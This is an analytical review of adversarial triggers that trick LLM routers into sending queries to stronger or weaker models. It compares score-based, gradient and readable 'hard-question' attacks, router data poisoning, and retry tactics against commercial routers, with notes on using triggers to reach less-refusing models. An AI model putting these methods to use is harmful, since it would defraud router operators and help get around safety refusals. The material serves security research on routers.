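Triggers can transfer better from one router to another than in the reverse direction, most clearly between the matrix factorization router and the BERT classifier. On MMLU, triggers built on matrix factorization moved 56% of the BERT classifier's weak-model queries, while triggers built on the BERT classifier moved only 16% of the matrix factorization router's. Triggers built on matrix factorization also transferred better on GSM8K (88% against 60%) and MT-Bench (96% against 79%).

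Some of these gaps arise because one target is easier to move than the other. On MMLU, triggers built on matrix factorization moved 74% of the fine-tuned LLM's weak-model queries, while triggers built on the fine-tuned LLM moved only 20% of matrix factorization's. Random tokens moved 68% of the fine-tuned LLM's queries and 6% of matrix factorization's, so the searched triggers added about 6 points on the fine-tuned LLM and 14 on matrix factorization. The difference in the two targets' susceptibility to random tokens more than accounts for the gap.

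The asymmetry between matrix factorization and the BERT classifier remains after the same correction. On MMLU, random tokens move 14% of the BERT classifier's weak-model queries to the strong model, and triggers built on matrix factorization add 42 points to that. Triggers built on the BERT classifier add 10 points over random tokens against matrix factorization.

Which direction of transfer has the higher rate can also depend on the questions. On MMLU, the rate is 81% from similarity-weighted ranking to the fine-tuned LLM and 53% in the opposite direction. On MT-Bench, the corresponding rates are 45% and 100%. A single similarity score for the two routers could not describe this pattern, because it would be the same in both directions and on every benchmark.

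The attacker's choice of surrogate is therefore important and hard to check. Matrix factorization was the best surrogate against similarity-weighted ranking and the BERT classifier, while similarity-weighted ranking was the best against matrix factorization. Against the fine-tuned LLM, the three surrogates' averages were within seven points of each other. Shafran and colleagues could make these comparisons because they had access to all four targets. An attacker facing a hidden target would have to send it test queries to find the best surrogate, which a zero-shot attacker cannot do.

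### Whether the fine-tuned LLM is harder to attack

Shafran and colleagues write that the LLM-based router has the lowest rates, "perhaps because it is the most complex of the four". They do not say whether these are its rates as a target or as a surrogate.

As a target, it does have the lowest average, with transferred triggers moving 62% of its weak-model queries. The average is 66% for matrix factorization, 72% for the BERT classifier and 81% for similarity-weighted ranking. The low figure comes mainly from MT-Bench, where the triggers moved 45% of its weak-model queries and at least 87% of every other router's. It was also the hardest target on GSM8K, at 63% compared with 76% to 78% for the others, but it was the easiest of the four on MMLU.

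Complexity is a poor explanation for why a router resists attack on one benchmark but not on another. Random tokens changed the routing of 68% of this router's weak-model queries on MMLU, which should not have happened if its eight billion parameters made it robust to odd text.

The white-box attack was also least effective against this router, so part of the low average is not due to transfer. The average rate after transfer is 71% of the white-box rate for the fine-tuned LLM and matrix factorization, and 72% for the BERT classifier. By this measure, hiding the router's scores protects all three about equally. The figure is higher, at 84%, for similarity-weighted ranking, which is also the router that random tokens move most easily overall.

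Transfer to the fine-tuned LLM largely failed only on MT-Bench. Random tokens moved 38% of that benchmark's weak-model queries to the strong model, and triggers from the three surrogates moved 39%, 45% and 51%. A white-box search on the fine-tuned LLM itself reached 73%, so better triggers existed, but searches on other routers rarely found them.

As a surrogate, the fine-tuned LLM averages 66%, the same as the BERT classifier. These averages are not quite comparable, because each surrogate is tested against a different set of three targets, and the fine-tuned LLM is never tested against itself. It is fairer to compare surrogates against the same target. The fine-tuned LLM was the worst surrogate against similarity-weighted ranking, tied with similarity-weighted ranking against the BERT classifier, and did better than the BERT classifier against matrix factorization. The remark therefore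 holds for the fine-tuned LLM as a target on two of the three benchmarks, and hardly at all as a surrogate.

### Answers after a transferred trigger

Rerouted queries get the strong model's answer, as in the white-box attack, but a transferred trigger leaves more queries with the weak model. Those queries include the trigger's ten extra tokens with no benefit, so an attacker who wants better answers has to consider both groups.

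Shafran and colleagues measured the change in benchmark scores for all twelve pairs, with Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model and three different weak models. The table gives the average change across pairs, with the range in brackets. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and changes on the other benchmarks are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Weak model | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
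| Mixtral 8x7B | −0.1 (−0.2 to 0.1) | 0.7 (−1.3 to 4.8) | 12.9 (6.8 to 18.6) |
| Mistral 7B | −0.1 (−0.2 to 0.0) | 3.4 (−2.9 to 7.9) | 13.0 (4.0 to 18.9) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.2) | 5.6 (−3.7 to 11.3) | 17.8 (11.2 to 24.3) |

The attack improved GSM8K scores for every pair and every weak model. The average gains were about three quarters of the white-box attack's gains of 17, 18 and 23 points. The upgrade rates on this benchmark differed by roughly the same ratio, at 73% for the transferred triggers and 98% for the white-box attack.

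Rerouting may not explain the whole gain. With Mixtral as the weak model, the transferred triggers moved about a third of all GSM8K questions to a model that scores 24 points higher. That should add about 8 points, but the measured gain was 12.9. The white-box results show a similar surplus, and the choice of test questions may explain both.

On MMLU, the changes depend on how far the weak model trails the strong one. Mixtral is only two points behind, so there was little to gain. With Llama 2, which is 22 points behind, the average improvement was 5.6 points.

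The largest losses on MMLU all occurred with the BERT classifier as surrogate and matrix factorization as target. Scores fell by 1.3 points with Mixtral as the weak model, 2.9 with Mistral and 3.7 with Llama 2. This pair also had the 16% upgrade rate, so the weak model still answered most of the questions originally routed to it. The trigger probably made those answers worse, more so for the less capable models. Any questions moved from the strong model to the weak one would also have lowered the scores.

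A trigger that fails to transfer can therefore leave a paying customer worse off than no trigger. Shafran and colleagues describe the MMLU losses as small, which is accurate for the average pair. But an attacker who cannot see which model the target router chooses has no simple way to tell whether a trigger helps or hurts without checking the quality of many answers.

The perplexity of the answers again changed little. It fell slightly in nearly every combination of pair and benchmark, by at most 1.9 points.

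### Four routers from one project

The routers in each of the twelve pairs differ mainly in their algorithms. All four routers share their training data and the two language models they were designed for, and Shafran and colleagues set every threshold to the same target share. An attacker who holds one of these routers and targets another therefore knows far more about the target than "black-box" suggests, even without knowing its algorithm.

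Similarity-weighted ranking and matrix factorization are even more alike, since both embed queries with an OpenAI model. Transfers between these two routers, one in each direction, produced the two highest averages in the main table, 88% and 91%. Excluding them lowers the overall average only from 70% to 66%.

The experiment shows that a trigger can still work on a router that uses a different algorithm when the training data stays the same. It does not test a change of data, which an attacker on a commercial service is more likely to face. A direct test would train the same algorithm on two unrelated sets of preferences and move triggers between the resulting routers. A milder version is possible with RouteLLM, because Ong and colleagues trained variants with and without GPT-4's judgements. Shafran and colleagues do not report testing transfer between those variants.

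Triggers can transfer poorly even between routers trained on the same comparisons, with success rates of 16% and 20% against matrix factorization on MMLU. An attacker therefore has little basis for predicting the rate against a router trained on different data. The 70% average is best read as the result for an unusually well-placed attacker and should not be expected from an arbitrary pair of routers.

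Lin et al. and Zhang et al. later ran their own attacks on the same four routers, so their comparisons between designs have the same limitation. Shafran et al. also tried their triggers on commercial routers outside RouteLLM, which they could access only through an interface.

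## Three commercial routers tested with ready-made triggers

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tested their triggers on commercial routers. They put each of their 40 existing triggers, ten built on each RouteLLM router, in front of the 72 MT-Bench questions. The attack was zero-shot, but the test gave the attacker one advantage. Because MT-Bench questions come without a formatting instruction, the trigger was at the very start of the prompt, where an application's user may not be able to put it.

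Shafran and colleagues meant to test four services but got results for only three. The fourth, Martian, was supposed to let customers list the models to choose from and cap the price per query or per million tokens. As of 14 November 2024 it appeared to ignore the list, because the answers were identical whether the researchers listed one model or several. Because the answers also didn't identify the model used, the researchers could not measure routing decisions. They reported the apparent bug to Martian and excluded the service, so their results don't show how robust its router was.

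### Unify

Unify let customers name the candidate models and set weights for quality, cost and two measures of speed. The cost and speed figures were computed in advance, and a neural network predicted each model's quality for each query. A trigger could therefore work only by changing the predicted quality.

Shafran and colleagues used GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They set Unify's speed weights to zero and adjusted the quality and cost weights by hand. With a weight of 1 on quality and 0.02 on cost, Unify sent 49% of the unmodified questions to GPT-4o. If Unify simply added the weighted figures, it chose GPT-4o when that model's predicted advantage in quality exceeded 0.02 times the difference in the cost figures, so the cost weight acted as a threshold. The researchers had calibrated this weight on the same questions they used for the test.

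The average upgrade rate was 79% for triggers built on similarity-weighted ranking, 88% for matrix factorization, 91% for the BERT classifier and 89% for the fine-tuned LLM. No trigger caused a downgrade. These rates imply that the share of questions sent to the strong model rose from 49% to between 89% and 95%. The bill for the 72 questions rose from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23, about 1.7 times as much.

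The four upgrade rates average 87%, higher than the 80% for transfer among the open-source routers on the same benchmark. Unify was a harder test in one respect, because its developers had trained the quality predictor on prompts from several open datasets, with a language model judging the answers. The triggers therefore also worked on a router with different training data.

Shafran and colleagues give no rate for random tokens on Unify, so it is unclear how much of the 87% comes from the search. If Unify's predictor was as easily disturbed as similarity-weighted ranking was on these questions, almost any odd string would have worked nearly as well.

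### NotDiamond

NotDiamond did not publish the details of its routing logic. Customers could ask it to maximize quality, or to balance quality against cost or speed. Shafran and colleagues chose the cost-aware setting with the same two models. They used a tool that returned the routing decision without forwarding the question to a model, so the test cost nothing and they had no bills to compare.

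The router sent 82% of the unmodified questions, about 59, to GPT-4o and the other 13 or so to the weak model. At average upgrade rates of 15% to 21%, the triggers moved two or three of the weak model's questions to GPT-4o. They also moved 1% to 3% of GPT-4o's questions to the weak model.

The net effect is small. With the highest upgrade rate and the lowest downgrade rate, the strong-model rate after the attack is

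0.82 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.21 ≈ 0.850,

and with the least favourable pair it is

0.82 × 0.97 + 0.18 × 0.15 ≈ 0.822.

The attack therefore raised the strong-model rate by somewhere between 0.2 and 3 percentage points, or at most about two questions in 72. An operator watching GPT-4o's share of traffic would not have noticed the increase.

The service already sent 82% of queries to the expensive model before any attack, so an attack could have added at most 18 percentage points. The split was similar when Shafran and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Mistral 7B or GPT-4o-mini, and Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3 Sonnet. The service apparently favoured the expensive model whatever the alternative was, so an operator who accepted that had few savings to lose to an attacker.

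However, the high starting rate does not explain the low upgrade rate. When o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, replaced GPT-4o, the router sent only 54% of the unmodified questions to the strong model. That left 46% that the triggers could upgrade, but the upgrade rate fell slightly, to between 13% and 16%, and the average downgrade rate rose to between 3% and 6%. Overall, the triggers increased the share of questions sent to the strong model by about 3 to 6 percentage points.

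Shafran and colleagues conclude that the attack is still effective but that NotDiamond is more robust than Unify. The comparison between the two routers is well supported, at least for these 40 triggers, but "effective" is a generous word for a gain of a few points. A trigger that sends some questions to a stronger model and others to a weaker one seems to disturb decisions near the threshold more than it pushes them in one direction.

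### OpenRouter and the value of a second try

OpenRouter's automatic router chose among Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. OpenRouter documented only that the choice depended on a query's size, subject and complexity. The router sent 96% of the unmodified questions to Llama, the cheapest of the three, and 4% to GPT-4o. It sent no questions to Claude, with or without triggers.

Here, nine of the 40 triggers switched all of Llama's questions to GPT-4o, which raised the bill for the 72 questions from $0.03 to $0.25. The other 31 triggers changed no decisions.

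Shafran and colleagues could not explain the pattern. The router may have sorted prompts into categories and given each category a model, with some triggers changing the category whatever the question was. Or nearly all the questions may have had similar scores, so that a trigger that lifted one over the threshold would lift them all.

Of the nine triggers that worked, four were built on similarity-weighted ranking, three on the fine-tuned LLM and two on matrix factorization. None of the ten built on the BERT classifier worked, although that surrogate had produced the best results on Unify. This is weak evidence that BERT was the wrong surrogate for OpenRouter. If the surrogate made no difference and the nine successes fell at random among the 40 triggers, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that one of the four groups of ten had none.

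On OpenRouter, an attacker who picks one of the 40 triggers at random has a 9 in 40 (22.5%) chance of success. The attacker would probably move none of the weak model's questions, but might move all of them. NotDiamond's average upgrade rate is similar, at 19%, but there the attacker could expect to move about a fifth of the questions.

Retrying changes the odds. The probability that five different triggers all fail is

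31/40 × 30/39 × 29/38 × 28/37 × 27/36 ≈ 0.26,

so at least one of the five works with probability of about 74%. With ten triggers the figure is about 95%, and on average the first success comes on the fourth attempt.

Each attempt takes one question, because a trigger that works on one of Llama's questions works on all of them. At the experiment's prices, finding a working trigger would cost about half a cent. The attacker needs to see which model answered, and the attack is no longer zero-shot after the first attempt, but the attacker ends up with a trigger known to reroute everything.

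The same strategy would have achieved much less on NotDiamond. Its selection tool made attempts free, but distinguishing a trigger with a 21% upgrade rate from one with a 15% rate would take hundreds of questions, and the better trigger would still be weak.

### What the settings contribute

The table compares the three services. Rates are percentages, and the strong-model rates after the attack for Unify and NotDiamond are calculated from the reported upgrade and downgrade rates.

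| Router and strong model | Strong-model rate before | Upgrade rate | Downgrade rate | Strong-model rate after | Bill for 72 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unify, GPT-4o | 49 | 79–91 | 0 | 89–95 | $0.13 → $0.21–0.23 |
| NotDiamond, GPT-4o | 82 | 15–21 | 1–3 | 82–85 | Not measured |
| NotDiamond, o1-mini | 54 | 13–16 | 3–6 | 57–60 | Not measured |
| OpenRouter, GPT-4o (9 triggers) | 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 | $0.03 → $0.25 |
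| OpenRouter, GPT-4o (31 triggers) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | $0.03, unchanged |

The last column doesn't reliably rank the routers' robustness, because the increase depends on how many questions each router already sent to the expensive model. OpenRouter's bill could rise eightfold because almost every question had gone to a very cheap model. The two bills imply that an average question cost about 0.35 cents on GPT-4o and 0.03 cents on Llama. At those prices, the same perfect trigger would have raised OpenRouter's bill about 1.9-fold if it had started with 49% of the questions on GPT-4o, as Unify did, and about 1.2-fold if it had started with NotDiamond's 82%.

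A trigger can make a query look harder, but the added cost also depends on which model the router uses for hard queries. On Unify and NotDiamond, the researchers picked two models that were far apart in price and ability. On OpenRouter, they used the existing pool, and a more expensive model in it never received a query.

Customers can change their own bills by similar amounts through a router's settings. In August 2026, OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* compared the default and maximum settings of a later router. The cost of running MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from $141 to $256, about as large an increase as the attack caused on Unify. The cost of running a set of coding questions rose from $297 to $1,325. An upgrade rate measured at one setting may therefore not hold at another. Shafran and colleagues measured Unify's 87% upgrade rate at a cost weight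 of 0.02 and report no other weight.

A direct customer of OpenRouter gains nothing from a trigger, because they pay for whichever model answers and could ask for GPT-4o themselves. Arbitrage is possible only against an application built on the router.

### What became of the services

The 2024 results describe products that have since changed or disappeared. Unify's router seems to be gone, though the two sources for this are weak. The directory LLM Reference marks it as deprecated in its entry *Unify*. The software vendor QVeris describes the router as a past product and compares today's Unify with "AI coworker" products that carry out office tasks.

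NotDiamond, which spells its name "Not Diamond", still sells routing. Customers can use a general-purpose router or train a custom one on their own data, according to the company's *What is Model Routing?*, which recommends custom routers for production use. A custom router is harder to imitate with a surrogate because outsiders do not have its training data. Not Diamond has also introduced a router for coding agents that picks a model at each step of a long session, so tests that attack one question at a time provide little evidence about its vulnerability.

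OpenRouter has replaced its automatic router three times. The first change came on 1 January 2025, when OpenRouter's *Happy New Year! Introducing a new Auto Router* (2025) announced a pool of 19 models and a test of routing with NotDiamond's engine. The router that Shafran and colleagues describe had only three models, so it almost certainly predates this change. Their OpenRouter and NotDiamond results can therefore count as tests of two different systems, which fits how differently the triggers behaved on them.

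The test became a lasting arrangement between OpenRouter and NotDiamond. An earlier edition of OpenRouter's *Auto Router* documentation, with a model list dated December 2025, describes the router as powered by NotDiamond. The router had a cost setting from 0 to 10, with a default of 7. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, also lists OpenRouter as a user of NotDiamond's routing, and NotDiamond's *Cut your OpenClaw costs by 50x* describes how customers can reach that routing through OpenRouter's automatic setting. An attack on OpenRouter's automatic router in that period was in effect an attack on NotDiamond's engine, but with a different model pool and different settings from those of 2024. Tang and colleagues' 2026 attack on OpenRouter therefore targeted a different router from the one that nine of the 40 triggers had defeated.

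In August 2026, OpenRouter replaced the old router, recognizable by the same cost setting and default, with one that sorted each prompt into one of about 30 types of task. The new router then chose among the models on which customers had spent the most for that type in the past seven days, within a price band set by the customer. A trigger could still have changed the type assigned to a prompt, but making a question look harder would not have been enough to get a model outside the price band.

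OpenRouter replaced that design after three months, announcing another rebuilt router on 6 November 2026. The current edition of OpenRouter's *Auto Router* describes a fast model that rates eleven aspects of each request, including how hard it is and whether a bigger model or more reasoning would help. The router weighs those ratings against current prices, benchmark results and the customer's cost tier, then picks a model and a level of reasoning effort. It also tends to keep a conversation on the same model, because switching costs extra.

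The ratings still depend on text that a user can influence, and a request that looks harder might now get more reasoning effort as well as a more expensive model. It is unknown whether ten stray tokens would have that effect on this router, and the 2024 rates do not help to answer the question. However, an attacker can now learn more from retrying, because OpenRouter names the chosen model in each response and, on request, lists the models it considered and the reason for its choice. Anyone with an account can see this for their own queries, so an attacker could test triggers there before using them on somebody else's application.

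## Gradients, scores or no access: two studies of the same four routers

Lin and colleagues published two attacks in March 2025, two months after Shafran and colleagues released their score-based trial-and-error search. The first uses the target router's gradients, and the second needs no access to the target. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran all three attacks on the four RouteLLM routers, so their results give some idea of what an attacker gains from each extra level of access.

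### A trigger built with gradients

The gradient attack adapts two older methods for fooling text classifiers, HotFlip (2017) and universal adversarial triggers (2019). The attacker collects M simple questions x_1 to x_M and looks for one trigger c that sends as many of them as possible to the strong model. The quantity to maximize is

(1/M) Σ 1[S(c‖x_i) > τ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the score with the trigger exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

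This count gives no useful gradient, because a small change to the trigger usually changes no decision at all. The search has to work on the underlying scores, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly write the objective as the average score, G(c) = (1/M) Σ S(c‖x_i). Inside the router's neural network, each token is a vector. The gradient g of G at one position of the trigger gives the direction in which that position's vector would have to move to raise the average score. Tokens cannot move gradually, so the attacker estimates the effect of swapping one token for another as

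change in G ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g,

where e_old and e_new are the two tokens' vectors. A single gradient computation provides this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The attacker takes the k most promising tokens, computes the true average score with each, keeps the best and repeats the process.

The score-based search has no such guide and tries 32 random tokens at a time, with no question attached when the trigger is universal.

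Lin and colleagues took their questions from Chatbot Arena and from 30% of the comparisons that GPT-4 had judged for RouteLLM. They kept only comparisons between a strong and a weak model, as defined by RouteLLM's tiers, and held back some of the data for testing. Zhang and colleagues, who reused the dataset, report that it contains 38,547 open-ended questions.

### A trigger distilled from hard questions

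The second attack relies on features that questions with high router scores tend to share. Lin and colleagues noticed that many follow a fixed layout, contain words such as "instruction" and "definition", and are longer than other questions. A trigger with the same features might make any question look hard.

To build one, the attacker runs N surrogate routers and has each of them score a large set of questions. The overall score of question i is a weighted average,

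P_i = Σ θ_j p_ij,

where p_ij is the score from router j and the weights θ_j add up to one. The weights depend on how accurate each router is. The attacker then gives the highest-scoring questions to GPT-4o and asks it for a phrase that captures their structure but not their subject. The resulting triggers are ordinary English. Some announce an analysis of a sentence, while others describe a change to a text or a step-by-step procedure.

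Judging by the average prompt lengths that Zhang and colleagues report, these triggers add about 249 characters to a question, compared with about 46 for the garbled triggers of the other two methods.

A trigger of this kind imitates a hard question rather than telling the router that the question is hard. Shafran and colleagues also tried telling the router directly, using four differently worded instructions to treat the query as complex. On GSM8K, none of the four upgraded more than 9% of weak-model queries on three of the routers. With matrix factorization, all four sent every strong-model query to the weak model. The BERT classifier's upgrade rate ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the wording. Routers classify text rather than follow instructions in it, so an instruction works only if it happens to resemble the queries that score highly.

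### What Lin and colleagues concluded

Lin and colleagues ran the gradient attack only on the fine-tuned LLM router, where it sent 76.5% of the simple test questions to the strong model and raised the router's score by an average of 53 percentage points. The hard-question attack, which uses no information from the target router, succeeded on 68.8% of questions on the same router, 37.4% on matrix factorization and 30.2% on similarity-weighted ranking. It raised their scores by an average of 40, 24 and 15 points, respectively. On the fine-tuned LLM router, the gradient attack's success rate was therefore only about eight points higher.

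They concluded from these results that more complex designs are generally more vulnerable, with routers built on deep neural networks the weakest and routers without a training phase the strongest. They suggest that neural networks amplify the trigger because they are so good at extracting features from text, while similarity-weighted ranking has no learned parameters for an attacker to manipulate.

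The point about parameters applies better to another attack in the same paper, which poisons the router's training data. Lin and colleagues added a fixed nonsense phrase to a tenth of the simple training questions and labeled them as needing the strong model. After training, the phrase sent 97.9% of test questions to the strong model on the fine-tuned LLM and 85.9% on matrix factorization. It had no effect on similarity-weighted ranking, where a longer phrase reached only 1.3%. But ordinary triggers are added to queries after training and change no parameters in any router, so similarity-weighted ranking's lack of parameters cannot explain why it resisted them.

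The evidence on ordinary triggers is also thin. A single router represents each class of design, and the BERT classifier, which is also a deep neural network, is missing. The success rates include simple questions that would have gone to the strong model anyway, and Lin and colleagues give neither the rate without a trigger nor the thresholds. The difference between 69% and 30% could partly reflect where each router's threshold was. (Their introduction gives a success rate of 72.77% against neural-network routers, which matches neither result for the fine-tuned LLM.)

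### Three methods on the same mathematics questions

Zhang and colleagues set every threshold at the benchmark's median score and measured true upgrade rates. They built ten triggers with each method and used GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. Their most complete results are for 100 GSM8K questions. The table gives these upgrade rates in percent, next to those that Shafran and colleagues measured on the same benchmark for ten random tokens.

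| Target | Score-based search | Hard-question attack | Gradient attack | Random tokens (Shafran and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 89.6 | 79.4 | Not run | 58 |
| Matrix factorization | 99.2 | 62.8 | Not run | 34 |
| BERT classifier | 98.6 | 90.4 | Not run | 37 |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 85.8 | 41.0 | 69.2 | 41 |

The score-based search was the most effective method against every router. The hard-question attack came within about eight points of the search on the BERT classifier but achieved less than half the search's rate on the fine-tuned LLM.

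The random tokens provide a baseline for these rates, although the two studies sampled different questions and used slightly different thresholds. On the BERT classifier, the hard-question attack did 53 points better than random tokens. On the fine-tuned LLM it did no better, so there is no sign that distilling features from hard questions helped on that router. A fairer control for a long, readable trigger would be a readable passage of the same length that is unrelated to hard questions, but neither study includes one.

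The hard-question triggers also caused a few downgrades. Without them, matrix factorization's 62.8% upgrade rate would have raised its strong-model rate from 50% to 81.4%. The reported rate is 79.8%, which implies that about 3% of the queries originally sent to the strong model moved to the weak one.

A trigger that describes a task could also confuse the model that answers. Lin and colleagues did not measure answer quality, but the accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues make a check possible. GPT-4o got 58% of these questions right and Mixtral 14%. The hard-question attack raised the BERT classifier's strong-model rate to 94.8%, so if the trigger did no harm, accuracy should be about

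0.948 × 58 + 0.052 × 14 ≈ 55.7%.

The measured accuracy was 55.3%. The same calculation comes within one point of the measured figure for every router and method. On mathematics questions, at least, the readable triggers barely harmed the answers.

### Why the gradient attack did worse than the search on scores

On the fine-tuned LLM, the gradient attack upgraded 69% of the weak model's GSM8K queries, compared with 86% for the score-based search. There were 50 such queries, so the difference is about eight questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the gradient attack's trigger, which was optimized on open-ended questions from real users and so carried over less well to mathematics. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the two methods did about equally well.

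Their later tests on open-ended questions support this explanation. On the fine-tuned LLM, with no defence in place, the gradient attack upgraded 100% of the weak model's queries, the hard-question attack 93% and the score-based search 86%. The score-based search had the same rate on both kinds of question, as expected, since its triggers were not tuned to particular questions. The gradient attack had an advantage in this test because the questions came from the dataset used to build its triggers.

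The MMLU result fits this explanation less well. Zhang and colleagues describe MMLU as similar to the open-ended questions, but it consists of multiple-choice exam questions. If moving away from open-ended questions weakened the gradient attack so much on mathematics, the attack should also have weakened somewhat on MMLU. Building a gradient trigger on mathematics questions and trying it on GSM8K would test the explanation more directly.

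An attacker who can compute gradients through a router can also compute its scores, and so can run the score-based search instead. The best attack available with more access is therefore always at least as strong as the best one with less. But a particular attack that uses more access can be weaker, because it may use that access to fit the trigger to the wrong questions.

Tang and colleagues later compared their own attack with all three methods. The table gives their strong-model rates in percent, averaged over six datasets. GraphRouter, P2L and RouterDC are open-source routers from outside the RouteLLM project.

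| Target | No trigger | Gradient attack | Hard-question attack | Score-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 40 | 69 | 53 | 77 |
| Matrix factorization | 56 | 77 | 64 | 88 |
| GraphRouter | 64 | 69 | 60 | 63 |
| P2L | 67 | 67 | 66 | 59 |
| RouterDC | 72 | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| OpenRouter | 27 | 44 | 42 | 44 |

The score-based search again did best on the two RouteLLM routers, followed by the gradient attack. The gradient trigger used against matrix factorization must have come from another router, because matrix factorization relies on a closed embedding model. All the triggers used against OpenRouter must also have come from other routers, since OpenRouter hides its scores and parameters. The three methods did about equally well there.

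No method was consistently best on the routers outside RouteLLM. On P2L, no method raised the strong-model rate, and the score-based triggers lowered it by eight points.

The hard-question attack was much less impressive in this comparison than in Zhang and colleagues' study. On the BERT classifier, it did about as well as appending a request to think step by step, which gave a strong-model rate of 52%. On matrix factorization, it did better than that request, with a rate of 64% against 54%.

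### Surrogates that include the target

The hard-question attack is a flawed test of an attacker without access, because the surrogates that Zhang and colleagues used to pick hard questions included the target. Lin and colleagues do not name their surrogates.

The advantage may be small, because the target's scores affect only the choice of questions. GPT-4o writes the trigger from the text of those questions, and the attacker doesn't refine it against the target. Even with the target among the surrogates, the success rate on the fine-tuned LLM was only 41%.

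The overlap may also matter. Zhang and colleagues selected questions that scored highly on all four routers, which excluded questions that scored highly on the other three but not on the target. An attacker without the target's scores would keep those questions, and GPT-4o might build the trigger around features that don't affect the target.

On MMLU, the hard-question trigger used by Tang and colleagues raised the BERT classifier's strong-model rate from 26% to 28%, a net gain of about 3% of the weak model's queries. Zhang and colleagues report upgrade rates above 75% for the same attack on this router. The overlap is only one possible cause of the difference. Just 26% of the unmodified queries were above the threshold, instead of half, so many weak-model queries needed a larger score increase to cross it. The wording of the triggers may also have differed.

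A fairer test would select the hard questions with three of the routers, attack the fourth, and repeat this for each router in turn. It would need only four sets of triggers and no new software. The three surrogates would still share their training data with the target, so even this test would favour the attacker.

### Transfer between the four routers

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether triggers carry over from one router to another. They tried each of six groups of triggers on four routers and three benchmarks, which gives twelve upgrade rates per group. For most groups, more than half of the rates exceeded 60%.

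This overstates transfer, because the twelve settings include the router on which the attacker built the trigger. That router accounts for three of the twelve settings for each group from the score-based search. If all three exceed 60% and seven of the twelve do in total, only four of the nine real transfers do. Most transfers could therefore fall short of 60% even if the finding is correct.

The rates for individual pairs of routers are more informative, but Zhang and colleagues give them only for the score-based search on GSM8K. Every transfer to the BERT classifier had a rate above 86%. Triggers built on matrix factorization and similarity-weighted ranking transferred well to every router except the fine-tuned LLM.

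The fine-tuned LLM was also the hardest target on GSM8K for Shafran and colleagues, but two of their three transfers to the BERT classifier had rates well below the lowest in the later study. Both groups used the same search, routers and benchmark, so the differences presumably come from the sample of questions, the prompt layout and the randomness of the search. Gaps of ten points therefore probably mean little.

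The fine-tuned LLM's resistance may not extend to other benchmarks, since it was the easiest target on MMLU in the earlier study.

### Forcing the weak model with each method

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a trigger meant to send queries to the weak model instead. The table gives the downgrade rates on GSM8K in percent.

| Target | Score-based search | Hard-question attack, reversed | Gradient attack |
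|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 71.4 | 17.8 | Not run |
| Matrix factorization | 94.8 | 77.4 | Not run |
| BERT classifier | 74.2 | 38.8 | Not run |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 10.4 | 29.8 | 8.6 |

Matrix factorization was by far the easiest router to trick into choosing the weaker model. The score-based search cut its accuracy from 38% to 15%, about what Mixtral achieves alone. The router's downgrade rate was above 54% for both methods on all three benchmarks, while most of the rates for the other routers were below 60%.

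On the fine-tuned LLM, the attack that needed the least access worked best. The gradient attack was counterproductive for the attacker. It moved 8.6% of the strong model's queries to the weak one, but the weak model's overall share still fell from 50% to 47.8%, so about 13% of the weak model's queries must have moved to the strong one. The score-based search backfired on the other two benchmarks, reducing the weak model's share to 32.5% on MMLU and 42.9% on MT-Bench.

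The readable trigger lowered this router's average score on GSM8K by 6.9 percentage points. The two garbled kinds raised it slightly, although the attacker had built them to lower it. This pattern supports the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that garbled text makes a query look more complex to this router.

Zhang and colleagues also found that such triggers can send harmful requests to a model that refuses fewer of them, increasing the number of harmful answers the system gives.

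### Conflicting rankings of the routers

The studies differ on which type of router is easiest to attack. The table gives success rates in percent for triggers meant to send queries to the strong model. The figures for Shafran and colleagues are averages over three benchmarks. The other columns are for the hard-question attack unless labeled otherwise.

| Target | Lin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, GSM8K | Zhang and colleagues, open-ended | Zhang and colleagues, GSM8K, scores | Shafran and colleagues, white-box | Shafran and colleagues, transfer |
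|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 30 | 79 | 100 | 90 | 96 | 81 |
| Matrix factorization | 37 | 63 | 98 | 99 | 93 | 66 |
| BERT classifier | Not tested | 90 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 72 |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 69 | 41 | 93 | 86 | 87 | 62 |

Of the three routers that both groups tested with the hard-question attack, Zhang and colleagues found the fine-tuned LLM the most resistant and similarity-weighted ranking the least, exactly the reverse of Lin and colleagues' order. The type of question does not seem to be the reason, because the fine-tuned LLM was still the most resistant of the four routers on open-ended questions from Lin and colleagues' dataset. All the rates on those questions were close to 100%, however.

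The thresholds are a more likely cause. Lin and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often on the routers whose scores rose most. Zhang and colleagues found no such link on GSM8K, where the hard-question attack raised similarity-weighted ranking's score by only 1.1 percentage points but moved 79% of its weak-model queries to the strong model. The same attack raised matrix factorization's score by 17.8 points and moved 63%. A rise of 1.1 points can move that many queries only if the threshold lies among similarity-weighted ranking's closely packed scores. If Lin and colleagues used one threshold for all three routers, or set it well above the typical score, similarity-weighted ranking would look robust for that reason alone.

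The two groups may not have tested the same version of this router. Lin and colleagues report a 15-point rise, more than ten times what Zhang and colleagues measured with the same method, and different questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Fitting the router to the cleaned dataset could have spread out its scores.

Lin and colleagues also conclude that complexity makes routers more vulnerable, which contradicts Shafran and colleagues' guess that it protects the fine-tuned LLM. Zhang and colleagues are not entirely consistent about which routers are especially vulnerable. Their introduction singles out the fine-tuned LLM for its upgrade rate of 100% on nearly all benchmarks, but their discussion of the results names the BERT classifier and similarity-weighted ranking.

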